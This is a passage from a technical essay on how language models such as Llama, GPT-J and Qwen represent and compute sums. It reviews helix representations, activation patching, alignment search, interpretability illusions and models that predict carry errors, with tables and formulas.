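where θ depends on the neuron. The second cosine is the wave in a+b that the model needs. The first factor is the square of the one in the Pizza algorithm, and it vanishes for the same pairs, such as 45+50 on the circle of period 10. So the same neuron design can behave like a Clock when it is split and more like a Pizza when it is mixed. Other neurons could fill the gaps if they read the two operands with different phases. Feucht and colleagues show that the arrows add up to roughly the right direction, but they don't give a rule that links what each neuron reads to the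 direction of its arrow. Yip and colleagues' finding that the output phase is twice the input phase is a rule of this kind, and a similar one for Llama would show why the arrows work for every pair of operands.

The account also doesn't fully explain how Llama determines the size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, but even a full set with the periods they list (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) would not be enough on its own. These periods all divide 100, so 95 and 195, both possible sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, have the same position on every circle. Something else in Llama must distinguish them, perhaps the straight-line part of the helix or a circle with a longer period, and the account doesn't yet explain which parts of the model provide it.

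## Changing the answer by editing the model's internal numbers

If Llama stores the sum of 36 and 59 as angles on several circles, then changing those angles to the ones for 94 should make it answer 94. An experiment like this can test an explanation of how the sum is represented, even if nobody knows how the neurons produce that representation.

### Broken, changed and predicted answers

If editing a model's activity replaces the correct answer, 95, with scattered errors, this shows only that the activity matters, which an ablation would also show. If the edit reliably changes the answer to another number, this is evidence that the activity carries information about the sum, but many different explanations would predict that. The strictest test is whether the answer changes to the number predicted by the explanation being tested, because an explanation that is wrong about the activity would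 usually predict a different number.

Ameisen and colleagues edited Claude's features for 36+59 and expected the answer to change to 92, but it changed to 91.

A test of predicted answers has five steps.

1. State the target. Write down the answer that the account predicts for each edit. To turn 95 into 94, for example, the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 must turn back by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees.
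2. Make the edit at the layer and token position that the account specifies. Ideally, it should be no larger than the differences between real prompts.
3. Count exact hits, meaning edits after which the predicted answer is the model's most probable token. Report near misses separately.
4. Check what should have stayed the same. An edit to the units digit should leave the tens digit alone, and an edit to the sum should not disrupt unrelated tasks.
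5. Repeat the test with random edits of the same size. Two numbers from 1 to 100 have 199 possible sums, so a blind guess would be right about once in 200 attempts, but on a question about months it would be right once in 12.

### Replacing an operand with its helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix when it reads an operand. On a prompt such as 21+59, they replaced the activity on the first operand's token with the helix for 36 and measured how much the logit of 95 rose. They generated the helix from their fitted formula, so its only information about 36 was the nine entries of B(36). They averaged the gain over 100 pairs of prompts and compared several replacements. The table gives each replacement's gain at its best layer.

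| What replaces the operand's activity | Gain in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activity for 36 (whole layer) | 8.34 |
| Helix: a line and four circles | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components of the real activity | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the real activity. The nine principal components, which are the directions along which the activity varies most, recover only 73 per cent, even though their values come from the real activity for the number 36. Leaving out the line reduces the effect only slightly, so most of the effect comes from the circles.

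A formula with this many terms might fit almost anything. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the activity for 36 might be paired with the helix position of 71. The shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the answer. They also fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it on the other 20 per cent, where it still outperformed the principal components. The second control is more relevant to steering, because the formula had to predict the activity for numbers it had not been fitted to.

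A rise in the logit for 95 is weaker evidence than GPT-J answering 95, because that logit can rise by 7.21 and still be lower than the logit for 80, the answer to 21+59. The share of patched prompts on which GPT-J answers 95 would be a more direct measure.

The helix also isn't everything GPT-J stores about a number. The principal components worked better than the helix when the task was to divide by 5 and round down, to multiply by 1.5, or to solve x−a=0. For the sum itself, at the last token, a nine-term helix in a+b worked better than 27 principal components at some layers of GPT-J. The same test gave weaker results in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use other algorithms as well.

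### Searching for the directions that carry a variable

Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used to find their 28 neurons, requires only a guess about which quantities the model computes, whereas fitting a helix requires a guess about the shape of the representation. Researchers using distributed alignment search first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique, calls "what-then-where".

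The method comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For addition, the variables are the two operands and the sum. Take 36+59 as the original prompt and 21+17 as the source. If the first operand takes its value from the source, the answer should be 21+59, or 80. If the second operand does, it should be 53, and if the sum does, 38. The search looks for a few directions in the residual stream that make the model behave in the same way when activity along them is copied from the source:

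$$h = h_o + R\,(R^T h_c - R^T h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the residual streams on the original prompt and the source, and the columns of R are the directions. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only R, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(o,c)} \ln P_R(\text{account's answer})$$

where $P_R$ is the model's probability after the copy. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short, which is the share of pairs in a test set D on which the model gives the account's answer:

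$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's answer after the copy} = \text{account's answer after the swap}\right]$$

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why researchers search for directions instead of neurons. The network decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the inputs are (0, 1), and we want to edit the hidden units as if the first input were 1, which should change the answer to yes. Copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers no. Rotating the two units by 20 degrees gives coordinates that equal the two inputs, and copying the first of these produces the right answer.

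Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and tested on 512 others. The 97 per cent success rate reported earlier for replacing the sum after layer 18 is an interchange accuracy.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the chosen directions hold the sum. If they held 21 and 17 separately, copying both would also make the model answer 38, even if the model had not added them yet. Geiger and colleagues found a case like this in BERT, a language model they tested on whether one sentence follows from another. Swapping the directions meant to hold the relation between two words, such as dog and mammal, gave an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, but those directions could be split almost perfectly into a part for each word. For the months questions, there is evidence that Llama does combine the operands. After the layer-18 MLP has run, the accuracy of swapping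 the starting month alone drops by about 80 points, so the operands are much harder to separate, as we would expect if the model has combined them.

### Moving a sum between months and numbers

In plain addition, the sum and the answer are the same number, so if a patch makes Llama answer 38, the copied directions could hold a sum or just a preference for the token "38". In a question about months, the sum and the answer differ. The answer to "What month is six months after August?" is February, but the intermediate sum should be 14.

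Feucht and colleagues copied activity from months questions into prompts of the form a+b=, using the directions found for the months answer together with those found for the sum. If their account is right, activity from the question about August should make Llama answer 14, whatever a and b are. Llama gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, and the patch never made it output a month. Sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, still produced different numbers.

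This is among the strongest results for any account of addition in a large model, because the prediction was specific, simply copying the answer would have produced "February", and the directions came from separate searches on each task.

The 60 per cent includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, so the rate of exact matches with the original prediction must be lower. Feucht and colleagues call this an echo and found it surprising. They suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds digit on questions about months, where sums are always small. A related possible reason is that 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. If the receiving prompt supplies the hundreds digit, a patch into 70+60 should tend to give 114 and a patch into 20+30 should tend to give 14. Sorting the existing results by the size of the receiving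 prompt's sum would test this.

When Llama got the month wrong on questions such as "twenty months after October", the patch still revealed the correct sum (here, 30) in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, the mistake probably arises later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. For example, copying from 6+8= into a months question should give February. At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40 per cent of the time, and for months the patched answers were about as accurate as Llama's own.

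The results for weekdays are less convincing. With Monday as 1, the sums came out four too high, so the researchers counted Monday as 5 when they predicted the results of patches in the other direction. For a later steering experiment, they counted Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results. Counting Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, so the two choices agree if the model ignores the tens digit. But the researchers chose both after seeing how the model behaved, and they acknowledge that this part is messy.

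### Turning the circles

A patch copies whatever the chosen directions contain, so it doesn't test whether the contents are circles. For that, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sum's cosine c and sine s on each circle. They then used the probes' directions to write in a new sum, n′. If the original point on the circle of period T is at a distance $r_T$ from the centre, its new coordinates are

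$$c' = \alpha\, r_T \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T} \qquad\qquad s' = \alpha\, r_T \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}$$

For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Steering the sum to 6 should change the answer to June. The edit moves the point from 180° to 0° on the circle of period 2, from 144° to 72° on the circle of period 5, and from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10. It also moves the points on the circles of periods 20 and 50.

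The factor α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the point would move around the circle at its natural distance from the centre. The main steering experiments used α = 10, which puts the point ten times as far out. Feucht and colleagues also plot average output probabilities at different strengths.

With α = 10, steering worked well on average in all four tasks, even though the probes had been trained only on addition. It was less reliable on individual prompts, working for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". The test on plain addition covered only operands from 0 to 10 and targets from 0 to 23.

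Feucht and colleagues write that the need for such a high α suggests the circles alone "may not fully override downstream computation". In its article about the same work, Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering", but in a footnote it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the edit enlarges the circles to many times their natural size. The footnote is more accurate, because the experiment shows that the circles can control the answer and that the researchers have read the angles correctly, but not that the model normally relies on these circles alone.

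Other representations of the sum may be counteracting the edit to the circles. The straight-line part of the helix still encodes the old sum, and neurons in other layers might too. A follow-up could edit the line as well as the circles. If a much smaller α then worked, the line would be part of the reason the first edit needed a larger one.

### Changing one digit at a time

Baeumel and colleagues' account instead predicts that an edit can change one digit of an answer without changing the others. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits being added in one column. For example, a neuron belongs to the units circuit if it responds similarly to 157+431 and 767+211, which both have 7+1 in the units column, and differently to sums with other units digits. They measured this with the Fisher score, which is high when a neuron's activity varies between such groups of prompts but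 little within them.

They then copied the activity of one circuit from a source prompt into the original one. For example, if the original sum is 347+231=578 and the source is 261+512=773, copying the units circuit should give 573, with only the last digit taken from the source. They tested each circuit on 200 pairs of prompts, none of which involved a carry. The table shows how often the answer changed to the predicted one.

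| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

A success requires matching a three-digit number exactly, so even the lower rates are far above chance. These results use the Fisher-score threshold that worked best for each circuit, and a threshold fixed in advance might produce lower rates.

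The edits do not change just one digit as reliably as claimed. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit in Llama 3 8B during addition, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, and the probability of the predicted answer rose by 31. The six other mixtures of original and source digits gained 18 points between them. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers outside these mixtures, so the edit often failed to produce any mixture, though when it did, the mixture was usually the predicted one.

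The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, on average about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them. Copying that much activity would probably change the answer under almost any explanation of how the model adds. The evidence for separate circuits is which digit changes, so it would be useful to copy random sets of neurons of the same size and see how often exactly one digit changes.

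Carries provide a harder test. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, into 347+231=578. The answer should become 582 if the circuit includes the carry and 572 if it doesn't. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A similar test on the tens circuit also favoured the answer without a carry. This fits their claim that the digit circuits work independently, but it also means the circuits don't explain how the model gets the tens digit of 36+59. Wen and colleagues steer the carry itself in Qwen3-4B, but their experiment is mainly relevant to predicting errors.

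### Activity outside the normal range

Edits can put a model into states that no real prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that these states can activate hidden pathways. When that happens, the model's answer is weak evidence of how it normally works.

Steering at ten times the natural radius may suppress other information about the sum as well as supply a new value. Llama rescales the residual stream before each block, so making one part of the vector much larger shrinks the rest.

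The experiment still provides some evidence, because a crude disturbance would be unlikely to produce the predicted month, especially with probes trained on a different task. The concern is mainly about how the model uses the circles at their normal size. Reporting the rate of exact hits at each strength, starting with α = 1, would show how much of the effect remains at that size.

Copying real activity is safer, but when a researcher copies only some directions, the result combines parts of two real states and may be a state that never occurs.

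### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a combination can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. It has three hidden units. For an input x, they have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, which makes it dormant.

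Now suppose the input is 3 and a researcher copies activity from a run on 8, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (5.5, 2.5, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2.5 + 3 = 8. This matches the predicted answer, but the third unit, which carries the signal, still has the value 3. The output changed because the first unit's difference between the two runs activated the second unit, which the network never uses in unedited runs.

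Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task. They used alignment search to find a direction that would make the model prefer John. The table shows how much each patch reduced the preference for Mary. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred John on average.

| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
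| All of the activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for Mary, so the direction inside it probably doesn't show how the model normally does the task. The direction's effect also collapsed once the researchers removed the part of it that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits in the residual stream, where the Llama searches were done, are less prone to the problem.

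Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues point out that the labels in the three-unit network are partly arbitrary, because the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal if we describe the hidden layer in rotated coordinates. They think their real cases are different, because a similar redescription would have to mix separate components of the model.

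Knockout tests can largely settle whether a model normally uses a pathway for addition, because removing a dormant pathway should do no harm. Llama got most sums wrong without the 28 neurons in layer 18, which write along the directions found for the sum. In GPT-J, removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. These results show that both models use activity along these directions on ordinary sums.

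A related problem is that a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it, as the residual-stream direction does in the table. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, find that this is common. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. For example, if copying the whole state raises the source answer's lead by 6 logits and copying one direction raises it by 9, the rest of the state must lower it by about 3. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates the sum more cleanly.

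The excess over the effect of copying the whole state comes largely from how the directions are trained. The usual objective for alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues also used, keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Interchange accuracy can hide the excess because it counts a prompt as one hit however large the effect is. Researchers should therefore report the logit change for both the learned directions and the whole state. This objection applies less to the helix, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the model's activity rather than to the effect of a patch, and on addition its gain was smaller than the whole layer's.

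### Alignment maps that do the adding

The directions in R are a simple kind of alignment map, the rule that connects a model's activity to an account's variables. A more flexible map can make the search meaningless. Suppose a model stores 36 and 59 separately at some layer, without having added them. A map could redescribe this pair as a sum of 95 and a second operand of 59. Setting the sum to 94 through this map would change the stored operands to 35 and 59, and the model would later answer 94. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had already computed the sum at that layer, because the addition was built into the map.

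Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex. Perfect interchange accuracy would then be no evidence for an account.

Researchers usually answer this objection by restricting alignment search to linear maps. The restriction helps with addition, because no linear map can turn the angles of two operands into the angle of their sum. But Sutter and colleagues conclude that the method still depends on an assumption about how models encode information, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Some evidence exists for addition, since researchers found numbers encoded along linear directions using helix fits and Fourier probes, neither of which was trained on the effects of edits.

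Linear maps can still fit accidental structure. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a search for 16 directions fits 65,536 numbers to only 3,584 pairs of prompts.

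Feucht and colleagues tested on new pairs, which guards against memorising the training pairs, but randomly chosen pairs contain many of the same sums as the training pairs. Holding out some sums entirely would be stricter. Researchers could also run the same search for a false account in which each sum has a fixed wrong partner, so that copying from 21+17 should produce 61 instead of 38. If the search also scores well on the false account, a high score on the true one is weak evidence that the model represents the sum.

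## Predicting which sums the model gets wrong

Every correct method of addition gives the same answers, so we can't always tell from correct sums which method a model uses. Mistakes are more informative because they depend on the method. A model that misses the carry in 36+59 should answer 85, while one that places the sum slightly off on a number line might answer 94 or 96. Errors are still mostly unused as evidence because many experiments so far have included only sums that the model gets right.

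### What counts as a prediction

An explanation can predict errors at three levels of detail: the overall pattern (for example, that most wrong answers are off by 10), which sums the model gets wrong, or the exact wrong answer it gives to each.

The overall pattern of errors is the weakest evidence, because different faults can produce the same pattern. An answer that is off by 10 could come from a missed carry, a misread tens digit, or a rough estimate of the sum combined with an exact last digit. For example, if the model estimates the sum of 36 and 59 as about 101 but gets the last digit, 5, right, the nearest number ending in 5 is 105, which is 10 too high.

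In a fair test, researchers use the explanation to predict the model's errors before anyone looks at them. For every sum, they should predict the probability that the model fails and its most likely wrong answer. Researchers who see the errors first can nearly always find some description that fits them.

The test also needs sums that were not used to fit the account, and picking these at random isn't enough. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows this with all the sums of two two-digit numbers. Adding one column involves two digits and perhaps an incoming carry, which makes only 200 combinations. A lookup table of the combinations found in a random 80 per cent of the sums solved all of the other 20 per cent. When the held-out sums were those with sustained chains of carries, it solved none. A list of digit pairs that tend to cause errors could pass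 a random test in the same way, without explaining the errors. A better test holds out whole groups, such as every sum with a 6 and a 9 in the units column, and keeps 36+59 and 59+36 together.

The account then has to beat a simple baseline. Almost any explanation predicts that large operands and many carries make a sum harder, so the baseline can be a regression on those two quantities:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 k)}}$$

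Here s is the size of the larger operand, k is the number of carries, and the weights w come from the sums set aside for fitting.

Accuracy is a poor way to compare the account with the baseline. For GPT-J on numbers from 0 to 99, a forecast that no sum ever fails would be 80.5 per cent accurate. The log loss is more useful:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

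where $y_i$ is 1 if the model gets sum i wrong and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of failure. Lower is better. If a sum fails, a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a forecast of 0.1 costs 2.30. If the sum comes out right, the costs are 0.69 and 0.11, so an account gains nothing by raising the alarm everywhere.

### Errors of ten

More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers on these sums are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that 45.7 per cent of those numbers are exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent are exactly 10 too high. Always guessing "10 too low" would therefore correctly predict nearly half of these numeric errors, so an explanation has to beat that rate.

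Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries explain the answers that are 10 too low, and they ruled out carrying as the cause. If missed carries were the cause, the units digits would add up to 10 or more in every such sum, compared with 45 per cent of sums in general. But such units digits were not significantly more common when the answer was 10 too low than when it wasn't. The test doesn't cover the answers that are 10 too high, which might come from carries that shouldn't have happened.

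They suggest instead that the errors arise when the model turns the sum's helix into logits. Across the possible answers from 0 to 198, the logits rise and fall, most often with a period of 10, so when the right answer is 95, the logits for 85 and 105 are also high. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

This explains the overall pattern after the fact, but it doesn't yet predict which sums fail. A wave of period 10 gives 85, 95 and 105 the same boost, so with a downward slope added, 85 would always score higher than 95. Something else must normally favour 95, perhaps the wave of period 100. Ten steps from its peak, that wave has dropped from 1 to 0.81, so 95 scores higher than 85 only if 0.19 times the wave's strength exceeds the slope's drop over ten numbers. Measuring the wave's strength and the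 slope for each sum would predict which sums fail. The slope can't explain answers that are 10 too high, so those would need another cause, such as an error in the angle on the period-100 circle.

Llama 3 8B makes similar mistakes when it adds more numbers. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. For 132+238+324+139=833, Llama is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. Both 823 and 633 resemble 833 as strings of digits, but they are further from it in value than 831 and 834 are.

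Levy and Geva argue that Llama probably represents the digits separately, because noise in a representation of the number's value would scatter the errors closely around the right answer. The observed errors are evidence against a plain number line, but they are much less useful for distinguishing between the remaining accounts. Circles, digit groups, and separate routes for rough size and last digit all allow a large error that leaves the last digit intact.

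### Heuristic neurons on failed sums

The researchers who proposed heuristic neurons looked for the cause of errors in Llama 3 8B by comparing 50 arithmetic prompts that it gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' first guess that they had too few. But together, all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less on the failed prompts.

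They conclude that the neurons promote the right answer too weakly on those prompts. This is a modest result for an account in which the neurons produce the answer, because a slight difference between two averages does little to predict which individual sums will fail.

The comparison also leaves out the support for wrong answers. Suppose that on one sum the neurons add 6 to the logit of the correct answer, 95, and 7 to the logit of 85. On another sum, they add 5 to the logit of the correct answer and 2 to the logit of the wrong answer with the most support. If nothing else affects the logits, the model gets only the first sum wrong, even though the correct answer has more support there. Researchers could run a much stronger test by adding up the same neurons' effects on every possible answer and checking whether the highest total belongs to the wrong answer Llama gave. To test the proposed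 rules as well as the choice of neurons, they would have to calculate each neuron's activity from its rule instead of reading it from the model.

### Carries from beyond the next column

A model that writes its answer from the left needs to know about a carry before it reaches the column that produces it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and n the number of operands, up to ten. The model then chooses the carry from two values:

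$$c \in \left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+n-1}{10} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The first value applies if no carry arrives from further right, and the second applies if the largest possible carry does. If the values differ, the model picks one at random. For the first digit of 147+293, t is 13 and both values are 1, so the model correctly starts with 4. For 147+255, t is 9 and the values are 0 and 1, so the model starts with 3 instead of 4 half the time.

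This rule uses only the digits of a sum to predict whether the model will get it wrong. Baeumel and colleagues tested it on models that write one digit at a time, using 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Predicted | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
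| Units carry, but tens don't | 236+125 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens carry directly | 252+163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246+155 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256+142 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors are concentrated where the account predicts, which is good evidence that distant carries are the difficulty. But the models get more of the hard sums right than the account allows. A model that used only the tens column could not distinguish the last two kinds of sum. If it carried more often, its accuracy would rise on one kind and fall equally on the other, so the two accuracies would always add up to about 100. They add up to 148, 143 and 174. All three models must therefore use some information from the units, so the one-column limit can't be literally true.

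Baeumel and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on accuracy for the first digit: 97.4 per cent with two operands, 92.8 with three and 87.8 with four. These figures treat every column sum as equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, not one time in 19. If each sum is weighted by how often it occurs, the same rule gives 95, 90 and 85 per cent. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8 per cent with two operands, above both versions of the limit.

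Predicting the exact wrong answer takes more than the rule. A model that misses the carry in 246+155=401 starts with 3, and would write 301 if it then added the other columns correctly. Instead, it tends to write 391, which is much closer to 401. For 256+142=398, a false carry tends to give 400. Tests on models that write digit by digit should therefore score the first wrong digit separately from the digits after it.

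Llama 3 outputs a three-digit answer as one token and gets nearly all of these sums right, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers. In 111382+111634=223016, the carry into the first token, 223, starts in the tens column, two places to the right of the thousands digit. On sums like this, Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the hundreds column produced the carry directly. Its accuracy on other digits ranged from 63 to 79 per cent, so distant carries explain only some of its errors.

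In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of the tens-digit neurons from 347+482, where the tens carry, into 347+231=578. The probability that the answer starts with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability that it starts with 6 rose by 48.8. Gemma has not yet written the tens digit at that step, so these neurons help it account for the carry in advance. This is evidence for the one-column signal, but it doesn't rule out a signal from the units.

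Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found related errors when they tested commercial models from 2025 on pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. They call an error a close carry if the first wrong digit is one too high and the next column totals 9, or one too low and the next column totals 10, counting any carry into that column. If first wrong digits were random, only about 2 per cent would fit this definition. Close carries and misaligned operands together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while the other two models mainly misaligned the operands.

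A formula with one fitted parameter largely accounts for the close carry errors. If each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p, a sum with m of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^m$. With p at 2 per cent, a sum with 5 close carries should be correct 90 per cent of the time, and one of the same length with 15 should be correct 74 per cent of the time. The formula assumes nothing about the network's internal workings, so it is a demanding baseline for any explanation that makes claims about them.

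### A noisy carry in Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues replace the random choice with a probability that depends on every column to the right. For Qwen3-4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers, they define the continuous carry into each digit, or carry potential, as

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits j columns to the right. In their account, Qwen rounds down a noisy estimate of Φ instead of its true value:

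$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance of losing a carry, which makes the digit one too low. The second is the chance of adding one, which makes it one too high.

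In 123+392+136=651, the units add up to 11, so the potential at the tens digit is 1.1. With σ = 0.05, the chance of losing the carry is Q(0.1/0.05) = Q(2), or about 2.3 per cent, and the chance of an extra carry is negligible. If the model does fail there, it should write 4 instead of 5. At the hundreds digit the potential is 1.51. The nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away, so the predicted error rate is practically zero. (Wen and colleagues fitted the noise to much longer numbers, so the figures only illustrate the formula.)

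For each digit, δ is the rest of the correct answer after that digit, read as a decimal. In 651, the digits after the 6 are 51, so δ is 0.51. A digit is at risk when the correct digits after it start with something like 99 or 00. In one example from the paper, the correct answer is 1315288899060 and Qwen wrote 1315289000060. Its first mistake is in the digit just before 899060, where it wrote 9 instead of 8. The account predicts an error in that direction, but the formula gives this mistake a chance of only about 2 per cent.

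Across 10,000 sums, the rate of off-by-one errors was high when the potential Φ was close to 1 or 2 and lowest around the halfway points. The best fit, with the noise σ ≈ 0.05 as its only fitted number, explains 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate between intervals of Φ. Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers and Gemma 3 4B on ten-digit numbers show the same shape, with noise of about 0.05 and 0.07 and R² of at least 0.70. When Qwen3-4B adds four numbers, the noise rises to 0.12, and with five it rises to 0.25. At a potential of 1.1, this would raise the predicted error rate from 2.3 per cent to 20 per cent with four numbers and 34 per cent with five.

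This account makes the most complete prediction of errors, covering the overall pattern, the digits at risk, and the first wrong digit. At one middle position, 657 of 705 errors were off by one, as the account predicts. A minority of errors seem to have another cause. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to read the column's own sum from the final layer, and it was right 89 per cent of the time on a set in which half the digits were wrong. The errors on which the probe failed did not cluster near the boundaries between digits.

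An R² of 0.80 doesn't mean that the account predicts 80 per cent of individual errors. Qwen ran without random sampling, so it would normally give the same answer to the same sum every time. The "noise" stands for whatever makes Qwen get one sum wrong and another right when both have the same potential, which the account doesn't explain.

The fitted noise also seems too small to explain how often Qwen fails. If δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error rate per digit is

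$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.04$$

If about ten digits are at risk and errors are independent, roughly two thirds of the answers should be completely right, but only 28 per cent were in the correction experiment's test set. The fit covers only off-by-one errors and omits intervals with few examples, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing predicted and actual errors at each position would show where the remaining errors occur.

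### The prediction at a whole number

When the potential is exactly 1, half of the noise falls below zero, so the formula predicts that the model will lose 50 per cent of these carries. This rate is the same whatever the size of the noise.

This is hard to believe for short sums. The potential at the tens digit is exactly 1 whenever two units digits add to 10, as in 36+54, which happens in 9 per cent of two-number sums. If half of those failed, accuracy could not exceed 95.5 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 98 per cent of sums of numbers from 0 to 99. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' results, because they didn't fit the formula to Llama, but it shows that the formula can't apply unchanged to every model and length.

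In long sums, potentials that are exact whole numbers are common only near the right-hand end. They occur about one time in ten at the tens digit, one in a hundred at the hundreds digit, and so on. Further left, a potential close to 1 is usually something like 0.997 or 1.004, where confusion is much more plausible than at exactly 1. The fit can't show what happens at exactly 1 because it uses intervals. For example, the formula's average over potentials from 1.00 to 1.05 is about 32 per cent.

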